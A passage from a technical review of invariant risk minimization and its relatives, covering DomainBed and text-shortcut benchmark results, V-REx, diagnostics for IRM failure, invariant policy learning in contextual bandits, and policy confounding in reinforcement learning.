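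- Colored MNIST, and Rotated MNIST, whose environments are angles of rotation.
- PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, whose environments are visual styles such as photographs and sketches.
- VLCS, which combines four photo collections.
- Terra Incognita, which uses Beery and colleagues' camera-trap images.

Each environment served once as the test environment while the others supplied the training data. For each algorithm and test environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter settings and held out 20% of the data from every environment to choose among the settings. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

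Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the winning setting in three ways. *Training validation* picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. *Leave-one-out* trains on all but one of the training environments, measures accuracy on the one left out, and averages over all such choices. *Test validation* picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test environment. They do not consider this last method a valid benchmark, and they limited it to one accuracy measurement for each of the 20 final models.

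The table gives the test accuracy of ERM, then of IRM-v1, in percent.

| Dataset | Training validation | Leave-one-out | Test validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 / 51.8 | 34.2 / 36.3 | 58.5 / 70.2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 / 97.9 | 98.0 / 97.7 | 98.1 / 97.9 |
| VLCS | 77.4 / 78.1 | 76.8 / 77.2 | 77.8 / 77.1 |
| PACS | 85.7 / 84.4 | 83.3 / 82.9 | 87.1 / 84.6 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 / 66.6 | 67.3 / 66.7 | 67.1 / 67.2 |
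| Terra Incognita | 47.2 / 47.9 | 46.2 / 44.0 | 52.7 / 50.9 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 / 35.7 | 40.8 / 35.3 | 41.6 / 36.0 |
| Average | 67.0 / 66.0 | 63.8 / 62.9 | 68.9 / 69.2 |

Ordinary training (ERM) leads IRM-v1 by about one point on average when models are selected using only training environments. When they are selected using test-environment data, IRM-v1 leads slightly, but only because of its 11.7-point lead on Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, the same change in selection widens ERM's average lead from 1.1 points to 1.8.

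The Colored MNIST scores are averages over three test environments, so they aren't comparable with the 17.1% and 66.9% above. The jump is easiest to explain when the test environment is the one with reversed colors. The validation data then come from environments where color is right 80% and 90% of the time. A model that follows color scores about 85% on these data, while one that ignores color scores at most 75%. Training validation therefore rejects the models that IRM-v1 is supposed to produce. Leave-one-out doesn't help, because color predicts the label in both remaining environments, and holding one out leaves only one for training, when IRM-v1 needs at least two to compare.

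Test validation shows that at least one good IRM-v1 model was among the 20 candidates, but it gives a practitioner no way to find that model without labelled data from the new environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm is incomplete without a method for choosing its settings, and that whoever proposes the algorithm should supply that method.

The six datasets other than Colored MNIST are weaker evidence against IRM than they may appear. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the environments in these datasets change what the images look like but probably not the correct label for a given image. ERM and IRM then have the same ideal solution, so theory predicts a tie.

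ERM was also stronger in this study than in earlier ones. It scored 85.7% on PACS, where the best published result had been 84.5%, and 67.5% on Office-Home, where it had been 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that this was due to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. They think of augmentation as a way to remove features without needing several environments. Random changes of color, for example, teach a network not to rely on color. But someone has to know in advance which features to remove, so they didn't use augmentation on the two MNIST datasets, where those features are known by construction.

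### Image comparisons since 2025

More recent comparisons show the same split. Yoshida and Slavakis compared ERM, IRM-v1 and two newer variants using the same 18-layer network. Colored FashionMNIST replaces the digits with pictures of clothes.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM-v1 | Bayesian IRM | BLOC-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 30.9% | 64.7% | 66.5% | 67.2% |
| Colored FashionMNIST | 28.4% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 67.3% |
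| PACS | 76.7% | 75.5% | 76.3% | 71.3% |
| VLCS | 57.7% | 58.4% | 56.7% | 51.2% |
| Average | 48.4% | 68.2% | 68.8% | 64.2% |

IRM-v1's 20-point average gain over ERM comes entirely from the two colored datasets. On PACS and VLCS, ERM averages 67.2% and IRM-v1 averages 67.0%, and neither of the newer variants beats ERM on either dataset.

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, follows the same pattern. On Colored MNIST, the average calibration error was 57.9 percentage points for ERM and 10.4 for IRM-v1, because ERM made high-confidence errors when the colors were reversed. On PACS and VLCS, IRM-v1 was slightly worse calibrated than ERM.

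IRM's advantage over ERM also depends on the amount of data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) measures accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples in Colored MNIST. With a small sample, ERM reached 60% and IRM 62%, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. With a larger sample, ERM reached 76% and IRM 84%. In the paper's synthetic experiments, both methods improved as the environments became more diverse, and IRM improved more.

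### Equal risks instead of equal classifiers

Krueger and colleagues proposed a simpler penalty than IRM-v1's, and it has become a standard competitor. Their method, V-REx (short for variance risk extrapolation), penalizes differences in risk between the $m$ training environments:

$$\min_f \ \sum_{e} R^e(f) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f), \dots, R^m(f)\big).$$

V-REx is the same as ERM when $\beta = 0$, and increasing $\beta$ pushes the risks in the different environments toward equality. On Colored MNIST, a model that uses color has a lower risk in the environment where color is more reliable, so the penalty discourages using color. V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy, close to IRM-v1's 66.9%.

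Equal risks and equal optimal classifiers are different requirements, however, and Example 1 separates them. Recall that $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. Let the three noise variances be $v_1$, $v_Y$ and $v_2$. The squared-error risk of the predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ is then

$$(a + b - 1)^2\, v_1 + (b - 1)^2\, v_Y + b^2\, v_2 .$$

In Example 1, $v_1$ and $v_Y$ are both 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and $v_2$ is always 1. The risk is the same in both environments only if the first two terms are zero, which requires $b = 1$ and $a = 0$. V-REx with a very large $\beta$ therefore selects $\hat Y = X_2$, which predicts from the effect and has a risk of 1 in both environments.

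IRM rules out the V-REx rule because the best coefficient on $X_2$ differs between the two environments. It selects $\hat Y = X_1$, whose coefficient is optimal in both, even though its risk is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. If an intervention holds $X_2$ at 1,000,000, the V-REx rule's squared error is about a trillion, while the IRM rule's error does not change.

If the environments differed only in $v_2$, equal risks would require $b = 0$, and both methods would choose $X_1$. V-REx works when the right predictor has the same error everywhere. In the cow problem, V-REx would fail if one country's photographs were blurrier than another's, because even a classifier that used only the animal's features would make more mistakes on the blurrier photographs. Krueger and colleagues confirmed this weakness in simulated regressions. In one setup where the noise in $Y$ varied, the mean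 squared error of the weights on the effects was 19.2 for V-REx and 0.10 for IRM-v1. Subtracting the variance of $Y$ from each risk did not solve the problem.

V-REx has an advantage over IRM-v1 when the distribution of inputs also changes between environments. Krueger and colleagues made three versions of Colored MNIST in which the training environments also had different mixes of classes, digits or shades, and V-REx outperformed IRM-v1 on all three. To check whether poor hyperparameters explained the gap, they tried 340 random combinations for each degree of imbalance. At some strong imbalances, IRM-v1 never beat guessing, and V-REx beat it in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials, so good settings were hard to find for both methods.

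V-REx was no better than ERM overall on four DomainBed datasets with training validation. It scored 52.1% on Colored MNIST, 77.9% on VLCS, 85.8% on PACS and 66.7% on Office-Home.

*RMBRec* (2026), a study of recommender systems, compares both kinds of penalty and describes the variance penalty as more stable. The weakest method in its comparison fixes $w$ at 1. The paper calls this method IRM-V2, but the method matches IRM-v1 from the 2019 paper. *RMBRec* attributes the weak result to the fixed classifier, which it says limits what the model can learn. This explanation is doubtful because $\Phi$ can absorb any nonzero rescaling of $w$.

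### Shortcuts in text

The most detailed recent evidence in IRM-v1's favor comes from *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. It uses DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to turn each text into 768 numbers. DistilBERT stays frozen, and ERM and IRM-v1 each train a single linear layer on those numbers. The tasks are to tell helpful book reviews from unhelpful ones (Amazon), sort news articles into four topics (AG News), and tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions (IMDB).

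The researchers created shortcuts in three ways:

- *Label-generated:* They inserted a word tied to the label, such as "pine" or "ash" for the two film genres, before common words like "the". The inserted word matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other.
- *Confounding:* A hidden random variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. Its effect on the label stayed fixed, but the word misreported it 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
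- *Selection:* They kept or dropped examples so that an existing feature agreed with the label in 70% or 90% of cases. For the film genres, this feature was the length of the description.

The test data reversed each shortcut. The table gives test accuracy for ERM, then for IRM-v1, averaged over three runs.

| Shortcut | Amazon | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7% / 67.2% | 41.7% / 79.8% | 14.7% / 72.8% |
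| Confounding | 50.1% / 63.8% | 24.4% / 69.9% | 62.2% / 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% / 72.1% | 75.6% / 83.6% | 20.9% / 70.1% |

IRM-v1 beat ordinary training in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On new data where the shortcuts from training still held, it did worse than ordinary training every time, by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

These results are less general than they look, for two reasons. First, the researchers chose $\lambda = 100$ because it gave the best or nearly the best accuracy under the reversed shortcut, which is a form of test validation. Second, the paper states that every penalty weight they tried consistently beat ERM, but its search results contradict this. Under confounding, ERM was more accurate than IRM-v1 at all four weights, on every dataset and at every level of label noise, and it beat the best of them by about one to three points. The search averaged over different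 strengths of the shortcut, which may explain why its results disagree with the main table.

Second, the gains depend partly on label noise, as they do in Colored MNIST. The label-generated experiments in the main table have 20% label noise. In the search on AG News, ERM scored 80.7% with clean labels, and IRM-v1 scored between 67.7% and 80.9%, depending on $\lambda$. With 25% noise, ERM fell to 30.9%, while IRM-v1 scored between 76.6% and 80.5%. On the other two datasets, however, IRM-v1 beat ERM on label-generated shortcuts even with clean labels.

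The study also tests more realistic shortcuts. In one experiment, models use biographies to distinguish between two professions, such as physicians and nurses. The training data were sampled so that gender matched the stereotype in 99% of cases in one environment and 80% in the other. A quarter of the labels were flipped, and the association was reversed in the test data. Over ten pairs, average accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRM-v1. The gain was larger when the professions were similar, because the text then gave ERM fewer alternatives to gender. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still below chance.

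The other experiment inserts "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. On reviews where the name contradicted the sentiment, IRM-v1 with $\lambda = 100$ scored 67.1% against 57.4% for ERM. On unmodified reviews it scored 71.6% against 75.9%, and its overall accuracy was also lower. With $\lambda = 10$, overall accuracy was slightly higher than ERM's (74.5% against 73.9%), but the model was more sensitive to the names than with $\lambda = 100$. The best $\lambda$ thus depends on how often one expects the shortcut to mislead.

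All the training environments in the study differ in a shortcut the researchers already knew about, which may not be true of natural groupings. According to the paper's review of earlier work, Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) found little benefit from IRM when the environments were genres of text, but more when they built environments that differed in a known bias. The film-genre task also needed the proportion of each genre to stay constant. If thrillers rose from 50% to 80% of all films, a description that fits both genres equally well would go from a 50% to an 80% chance of being a thriller, so no single classifier could be optimal both before and after the change.

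### Large language models

Evidence about IRM-v1 in larger language models is scarce. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) states that nobody had adapted IRM or its main relatives to text generation with LoRA, a common way to fine-tune large models by training small added matrices instead of all the weights.

*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) finds that training a language model on incorrect reasoning can help it on new kinds of problems, but it uses the invariance idea only to interpret this result. It treats each category of error as an environment, the body of the model as $\Phi$, and the final layer that scores possible next words as $w$. It argues that if the errors are varied enough, the model has to learn features that are useful across all of them. This is a plausible explanation for a gain from more varied data, but it isn't evidence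 that the IRM-v1 penalty would produce the same gain.

### Signs that IRM-v1 has failed

If a model gives nearly the same output for every training input and its training accuracy is close to the share of the most common class, it has probably collapsed to a constant predictor. Krueger and colleagues found that both penalties push a network toward a constant if they become strong before it has learned any predictive features. On Colored MNIST, higher accuracy in the test than in training is also a sign of failure. It usually means that the model has learned the opposite of the color rule, which happens to work when the colors reverse in the test.

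A penalty close to zero does not show that training succeeded. Krueger and colleagues trained a network on Colored MNIST with ERM until it memorized the training images, and both the IRM-v1 and V-REx penalties became small, although neither was part of the objective. Yoshida and Slavakis proved that a low training risk guarantees a small penalty. In their experiments, IRM-v1's penalty approached zero over the last 50 passes through the data, but its test accuracy was lower than that of their modified versions, whose penalties stayed higher. Comparing accuracy on training images with accuracy on new images from the same environments is a useful check for memorization. On Colored MNIST, training accuracy above 85% can come only from memorization.

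The results can also change sharply with $\lambda$ and its schedule. In one selection experiment in the text study, raising $\lambda$ from 100 to 125 reduced accuracy on AG News from 79.7% to 61.2%. On Colored MNIST, Krueger and colleagues got the best results by raising the penalty after about 100 passes, when the network had learned predictive features but had not yet begun to memorize. They suggest timing the increase by when training accuracy starts to exceed validation accuracy, which requires no test data. But they derived this rule from the same Colored MNIST runs and had not tried it on another task.

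Part of the instability comes from enforcing a strict constraint with a squared penalty, which requires an ever larger $\lambda$. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* recommends the augmented Lagrangian method instead, which adds a second term that accumulates the remaining violation during training, so a moderate penalty weight of around 10 is enough. This method makes the constraint easier to satisfy but does not change which predictors satisfy it.

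The remaining failure occurs when the shortcut is equally reliable in every training environment, because the data then contain no evidence against it. Yoshida and Slavakis tested this with a regression on five causes and five effects of the target. As they made two environments more alike, the mean squared error in the weights on the causes rose from 0.49 to 0.80 to 1.42. A model that ignored the causes altogether would have an error of 1.

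To check for this problem before using IRM-v1, one can train an ordinary model and test whether the relation between its features and the label differs across environments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* proposes a measure of this kind. A low value for the ordinary model's features suggests that the environments may not reveal the shortcut. During IRM training, however, a falling value can be a good sign, because it may mean the model is discarding color.

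## Does invariance help when a system chooses actions but not its later inputs?

In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues suggested treating reinforcement learning episodes as environments so that policies would rely on "the invariant part of behaviour leading to reward", but they did not say what exactly would have to be invariant.

The easiest place to make it precise is the *contextual bandit*, a one-step decision problem. In each round a system sees a context, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the action has no effect on later contexts. A clinic that picks one dose for each new patient faces roughly this problem. Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Policy Learning*, extend it to several environments. Their model has observed covariates $X$, hidden covariates $U$, an action $A$ and a reward $R$. An environment, such as a hospital, may change the distributions of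 $X$ and $U$, but not how the reward depends on $X$, $U$ and $A$. The policy $\pi$ sees only $X$, and the goal is the highest expected reward in the worst environment:

$$\max_\pi \ \min_{e} \ \mathbb{E}^{\pi,e}[R].$$

The system learns from logs, which record what happened under an older policy.

### When pooling the data is enough

Invariance is unnecessary if nothing relevant is hidden. The distribution of $R$ given $X$ and $A$ is then the same in every environment, so the best action for a given $x$ is also the same, and sufficient data from one environment would be enough to find it. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that pooling all the data and choosing the action with the highest average reward at each $x$ solves the worst-case problem.

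A hidden variable $U$ can break this invariance because the average reward at a given $x$ depends on which values of $U$ are likely there. If an environment changes which values are likely, the average can shift. If $U$ is unrelated to $X$ and has the same distribution in every environment, it only adds noise. Many standard methods for learning from logs assume such shifts don't occur. The thesis *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) lists this assumption among the limitations of its own methods and warns that a large enough shift could make their results misleading.

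### A covariate that changes its meaning

In the 2021 paper's main example, there are two observed covariates and two actions:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \gamma_e U + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow \alpha_e + \text{noise},$$
$$R \leftarrow \begin{cases} \beta_1 X_2 + U + \text{noise} & \text{if } A = 0 \\ \beta_2 X_2 - U + \text{noise} & \text{if } A = 1. \end{cases}$$

Only $\gamma_e$ and $\alpha_e$ change between environments. $X_1$ has no effect on the reward for a given action, but it is a clue to $U$, which determines which action is better. If $\gamma_e$ changes sign, $X_1$ becomes a misleading clue.

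As a numerical example, let $\beta_1 = 1$, $\beta_2 = -1$ and $\alpha_e = 0$, and let $U$ and all the noise be standard Gaussian. The average reward of action 0 is then $X_2 + \frac{\gamma_e}{1+\gamma_e^2}X_1$. The coefficient on $X_1$ is 0.5 for $\gamma_e = 1$, 0.4 for $\gamma_e = 0.5$ and $-0.5$ for $\gamma_e = -1$. The table gives the expected reward of three policies. The middle one comes from an ordinary regression of reward on both covariates, fitted to equal amounts of data from the two training environments.

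| Environment | Policy using $X_2$ | Policy using $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Policy using $X_2$ and $U$, if $U$ were measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.13 |
| Training, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1.13 |
| New, $\gamma = 0$ | 0.80 | 0.72 | 1.13 |
| New, $\gamma = -1$ | 0.80 | 0.36 | 1.13 |

The policy that ignores $X_1$ is better only when $\gamma$ is below about 0.23. Measuring the hidden variable would work better than either policy, so a practitioner who suspects a particular hidden variable should try to record it before turning to invariance.

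The paper represents the example as a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. The environment has arrows to $X_1$ and $X_2$, $U$ has arrows to $X_1$ and $R$, and $X_2$ has an arrow to $R$. Both covariates have arrows to $A$, because the policy may use them, and $A$ has an arrow to $R$. The trouble lies in the path

$$e \rightarrow X_1 \leftarrow U \rightarrow R.$$

This path carries no information if we ignore $X_1$, because the environment and $U$ are independent. They become dependent once we know $X_1$. A large positive $X_1$ suggests that $U$ has the same sign as $\gamma$, so the expected reward now depends on the environment.

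### What an invariant policy guarantees

A set $S$ of observed covariates is *invariant* if, under policies that use only $S$, the graph makes the reward independent of the environment given the covariates in $S$. For any such policy and any two environments $e$ and $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi,e}[R \mid X_S = x] = \mathbb{E}^{\pi,f}[R \mid X_S = x].$$

In the example, $\{X_2\}$ is invariant and no set containing $X_1$ is. An invariant policy's total reward can still vary. If the mean of $X_2$ rises from 0 to 2, the $X_2$ policy's expected reward rises from 0.80 to 2.02.

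Saengkyongam and colleagues prove a guarantee for cases where at least one invariant set exists. The invariant policy with the highest reward in the training environments gets at least as much reward in every environment, including new ones, as any policy that always takes the same action. This holds because the policy takes the best action at each value of $X_S$, and the ranking of actions at each value is the same in every environment.

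Two further assumptions give a stronger result, that no policy of any kind has a higher worst-case reward:

- Every hidden variable directly affects the reward. Otherwise two sets can each be invariant although their union is not, and the one that earns more in training may earn less later.
- Every environment has a counterpart with the same distribution of $X$ in which the unstable covariates are unrelated to $U$. In the example, the counterpart of $\gamma = 1$ has an $X_1$ with the same variance that is pure noise. The policy using both covariates would earn 0.67 there, against 0.80 for the invariant one.

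The second assumption makes the set of possible environments harsh enough that caution is worthwhile. If $\gamma$ always stayed between 0.5 and 1, the invariant policy would give up reward without any benefit.

The whole framework also assumes *full support*, meaning that $X$ can take any value in its range in every environment. New environments may change how often each kind of patient appears, but they may not include patients unlike any seen before. The guarantees therefore don't cover extrapolation, such as applying a dosing policy learned from adults to children. Full support is also hard to satisfy with images.

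### Subsets against learned representations

Like invariant causal prediction (ICP), this method searches through subsets of covariates instead of using the IRM-v1 penalty. The example shows that the choice matters. Suppose the logs come from a policy that picks actions by coin flip, and we use IRM to fit the reward of action 0 with $f = aX_1 + bX_2$. The penalty is zero when

$$a^2(\gamma^2 + 1) + b^2 = a\gamma + b.$$

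For the training values $\gamma = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, one solution is the stable rule, $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. IRM instead selects another solution, $a = b = \tfrac23$, because its total squared error is lower (3.67 against 4). The penalty does not cause this choice, because the selected predictor also satisfies the full IRM constraint. All the variables are Gaussian, so the average reward given $f$ equals $f$ in both environments. If we fit the other action in the same way, the resulting policy chooses action 0 whenever $X_1 + X_2$ is positive. At $\gamma = -1$ it earns exactly 0, the same as always taking one action.

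A third environment with a different $\gamma$ would rule out this solution. The subset search needs only two environments because it has four candidates, and both sets that contain $X_1$ fail when its coefficient changes from 0.5 to 0.4. However, like ICP, the search needs meaningful covariates, and the number of subsets grows quickly with the number of covariates. Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest using a greedy search to handle this growth.

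### Testing a policy that nobody followed

Invariance is defined for rewards under a policy that uses only $S$, but the logs usually come from a policy that also used other variables. Suppose the old policy chose action 0 with probability 0.8 when $X_1$ was positive and 0.2 when it was negative. The logged actions then carry information about $X_1$, and hence about $U$. At every value of $X_2$, the average logged reward is 0.34 in the environment with $\gamma = 1$ and 0.21 in the one with $\gamma = 0.5$. With enough data, a direct test would therefore reject $\{X_2\}$, even though it is the correct set. If the old policy had chosen each action with probability 0.5, both averages would be zero.

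The remedy is to resample the logs so that they look as if a different policy had produced them:

1. Choose a test policy $\pi^S$ that uses only the covariates in $S$, such as a coin flip.
2. Give each logged round the weight $\pi^S(a \mid x_S)\,/\,\pi^0(a \mid x)$, where $\pi^0$ is the old policy. In the example, rounds with the usual action get 0.625 and rounds with the rare action get 2.5.
3. Within each environment, draw a smaller sample of distinct rounds, favoring those with high weights.
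4. Predict reward from $S$ in the new sample, and test whether the prediction errors have the same mean in every environment.

Many invariance tests cannot be written in terms of weighted averages, so weighting the rounds would not be enough. Under the paper's assumptions, a set $S$ that is invariant for one policy using only $S$ is invariant for all such policies, so testing one of them is enough. The method then fits a reward model for each set that passes the test, weighting each round by $1/\pi^0(a \mid x)$, and keeps the set whose best policy has the highest estimated reward.

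Resampling leaves much less data to work with, because its guarantee requires the new sample to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of logged rounds. The old policy must also have given every action some chance in every context and chosen actions using only recorded covariates. As with IRM, sets that look invariant in the training environments must be invariant in all environments.

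### Simulations and warfarin doses

Saengkyongam and colleagues simulated a version of the example with three actions and randomly drawn coefficients. They trained two policies on 10,000 rounds, an invariant policy using only $X_2$ and another using both covariates. They then measured each policy's *regret*, the reward lost relative to the best policy for each environment, in many new environments. The invariant policy's regret stayed bounded with either two or six training environments. The other policy's regret was unbounded and could grow large in environments far from the training ones.

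In that simulation, the method was given the invariant set. A second simulation, with 500 repetitions at each of five sample sizes from 1,000 to 81,000, checked whether the test could find that set. The test nearly always accepted $\{X_2\}$ and accepted the other sets less and less often as the data grew. For the same total amount of data, the test detected unstable sets better when there were more environments.

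The real data concern warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies widely between patients. The dataset covers about 5,700 patients from 21 research groups on four continents and includes each patient's best dose, so the reward of any action can be calculated. The actions were a low, medium or high dose, and the reward was higher when the chosen level was closer to the best dose. (The paper's printed formula lacks the minus sign this requires.) The researchers sorted the 21 groups into four clusters by the racial makeup of their patients, as a stand-in for continents. They kept the ten most predictive features, two of them genetic, and simulated logs from a policy based on body mass index.

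Each cluster served once as the unseen environment. The invariant method took the 20 feature subsets with the highest p-values in the invariance test and kept the three with the highest estimated reward. One baseline chose subsets by reward alone, and another used all ten features. All three methods achieved about the same reward on every cluster. The researchers suggest that the clusters may not differ much. Another possibility is that the ten features already include most of what matters, in which case, according to the theory, invariance would not help.

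They then created the problem the method is meant to solve by replacing the two genetic features with an artificial one that combined them with a different strength in each cluster. The simulated old policy also used this feature. The invariant method now beat both baselines in most held-out clusters and nearly matched a version set up in advance to avoid the artificial feature. It failed when one particular cluster was held out, apparently because the other three did not differ enough for the test to reject the artificial feature. The study therefore shows that the method can remove an unstable feature planted in realistic data, but it found no benefit on the unmodified data.

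### When the hidden variable also drove the logged actions

Correct resampling weights require that the old policy relied only on recorded covariates, but people often act on unrecorded information. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a driver who brakes because of bad weather that also makes an accident more likely. If the log omits the weather, braking may appear to cause accidents.

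The method combines several source datasets to learn a policy for one specified target environment. To separate the effect of an action from that of the hidden variable, it uses variables such as *instruments*, which affect the action but influence the reward only through it, and *proxies*, which provide information about the hidden variable. It optimizes a pessimistic estimate of the reward, which discourages actions that the data barely cover. For contextual bandits with simple linear models, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the amount of data. Unlike the 2021 method, this one needs a causal graph that marks which mechanisms may differ between the sources and the target, so it takes the invariances as given rather than discovering them.

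Another option is to estimate the missing covariates from the observed ones. *Learning with Incomplete Context* (2025) studies bandits that do this using a relation learned from historical data. Its guarantees hold under a mild shift in the observed covariates as long as that relation stays the same. The example above violates this condition. If the historical data included $U$ at $\gamma = 1$, the system would learn to estimate it as $X_1/2$, but at $\gamma = -1$ the right estimate is $-X_1/2$.

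### Keeping the part that changes

An invariant policy ignores unstable covariates even where they are useful, which is wasteful if the system can observe rewards after deployment. In *Invariance-based dynamic regret minimization*, Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2026) instead use invariance as a starting point for online learning. They assume that expected reward is linear in the features, with coefficients that split into a fixed part and a part that changes over time. Their algorithm, ISD-linUCB, estimates the fixed part from old logs and learns only the changing part online.

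For a standard linear bandit algorithm, regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $p\sqrt{T}$, where $p$ is the total number of dimensions. With enough old data, ISD-linUCB reduces this to $p_{\text{res}}\sqrt{T}$, where $p_{\text{res}}$ is the number of dimensions that change. In simulations with two changing dimensions, its regret stayed about constant as the total rose from 3 to 10, while the standard algorithm's regret rose steadily. ISD-linUCB was given the fixed dimensions in those simulations. When it had to estimate them from 1,000, 3,500 or 8,000 old observations, its regret was still lower than the standard algorithm's in each case.

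Treating a fixed dimension as changing only wastes some data, but treating a changing one as fixed is worse because it makes the algorithm rely on an outdated average. The analysis also assumes that the old policy explored every direction, that the features in the two parts are uncorrelated, and that the coefficients stay constant during the online phase.

### Choosing needs less than predicting

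A system can choose the best action without predicting each action's reward accurately, as long as it compares the actions correctly. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* (Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues, 2023) uses this to relax the invariance requirement. A set of covariates is *effect-invariant* if, given those covariates, the difference in average reward between any two actions is the same in every environment. Average rewards can still vary between environments if, for given covariates, they shift by the same amount for every action.

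In their example, the reward is

$$R = 2e + X + U + A(1 + X) + \text{noise}, \qquad e \in \{1, -1\},$$

where $A = 1$ means treating a patient. The environment shifts the reward directly, so no set of covariates is invariant in the full sense. But the average effect of treatment is $1 + x$ in both environments, and the best rule is always to treat when $x > -1$. The guarantees resemble those of the 2021 paper, including the need for a harsh enough set of environments if the policy is to be worst-case optimal. One could relax the requirement further and ask only that the best action stay the same, but the paper notes that this is not enough for its guarantees.

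Tests for full invariance and effect-invariance gave different results on data from HeartSteps, a 42-day trial of a phone app that encouraged people to walk. Up to five times a day, the app decided at random whether to send a suggestion. The researchers treated each of 27 users as an environment, with about 160 decisions per user, and measured steps in the next 30 minutes. They tested subsets of four covariates: time of day, location, how often the user opened the app, and the variability of the user's recent step counts. At the 5% level, every subset failed the test for full invariance, but five passed the test for effect-invariance. Time of day alone passed with a p-value of 0.61, while two of the five only just passed, with p-values of 0.08 and 0.09. Every subset that included app use clearly failed.

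The trial was over, so the researchers compared policies in a simulation built on its data, leaving out one user at a time. The policy based on effect-invariant sets did better on the left-out users than one that used all four covariates. This is better evidence than the warfarin study because the researchers didn't have to add an unstable covariate themselves. But the analysis treats each user's decisions as separate rounds, while the app's actions may change the situations in which it later chooses. For example, a user who gets five suggestions in a day may start to ignore them.

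## What changes when actions affect later inputs?

A bad action in a bandit problem reduces only one reward, but in a Markov decision process (MDP) it also changes the next state, and with it the data the system learns from.

Actions that affect later inputs pose a different problem from environments that merely arrive one after another. Alesiani, Yu and Niepert (2023), in *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization*, consider hospitals that send their patient records in turn, so the learner can't compute a penalty over all of them at once. Their method carries forward what it learned from earlier hospitals as a probability distribution over the model's parameters. The model's predictions don't affect the next hospital's patients, so this is still supervised learning.

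### An agent can create its own spurious features

An agent can create new spurious relations by getting better at its task, whereas in supervised learning they are in the data before training starts. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this *policy confounding* in *Bad Habits* and illustrate it with a small maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of the same color. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step. The signal is visible only at the start, so the agent seems to need to remember it.

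A trained agent, however, takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. Its location then reveals the signal, so it can forget the signal without losing reward. Suau and colleagues added ice that pushed the agent from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, a standard method that learns only from the current policy's data, could then no longer choose the right goal.

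A representation is *Markov* if, for every state and action, it determines the reward and the distribution of its own next value. It is *π-Markov* if this holds for the states and actions that occur under the policy π. Once the agent has left the start, its location is π-Markov for the trained policy but not Markov. Suau and colleagues prove that if a policy allows a smaller representation than the task requires, the policy has confounded that representation.

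Comparing environments may not reveal the problem. Suppose the signal is green in 50% of episodes in one environment and 70% in another, and we predict the final reward from the agent's location alone. The table gives the average reward at the green goal, ignoring step costs, for policies that choose the wrong goal at different rates.

| Chance of choosing the wrong goal | Signal green 50% of the time | Signal green 70% of the time |
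|---|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0% (trained) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Data from a random policy show that location is an unstable feature, but this evidence disappears as the policy improves. In data from the trained policy, location looks perfectly stable, so a representation that has dropped the signal would satisfy an IRM constraint on reward prediction. More environments of this kind would not help if the same policy collected the data in all of them.

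This differs from the bandit setting, where Saengkyongam and colleagues could test a set of covariates under any policy that used only that set. In the maze, the random policy and the trained policy both can act on the current observation alone, yet location passes the test under one and fails it under the other. The bandit result assumes that any independence in the data reflects the causal graph, and a deterministic policy can violate that assumption.

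The same issue affects a common definition of invariance in reinforcement learning. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call a representation $\Phi$ causally invariant if

$$P_e(R \mid \Phi(S), A) = P_{e'}(R \mid \Phi(S), A)$$

for all environments $e$ and $e'$. The policy does not appear in this condition. But if $\Phi$ leaves out part of the state, both sides depend on which policy collected the data.

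One remedy is more varied data. Suau and colleagues compared PPO with DQN, which learns from a stored buffer of past experience, in three small grid worlds. In altered versions, PPO's return rose and then fell as its policy settled, while DQN's stayed optimal. DQN's performance in the icy maze also declined when they cut its buffer from 100,000 experiences to 10,000, but keeping 10% random exploration helped even with the small buffer. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones fixed the problem in the maze, but not in a task where the agent must fetch a key before walking to a door. Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in realistic tasks.

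Part of a remedy may already exist in standard algorithms. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, studies the *advantage*, the return of an action in a state minus the average return for the agent's representation of that state. He shows that it equals

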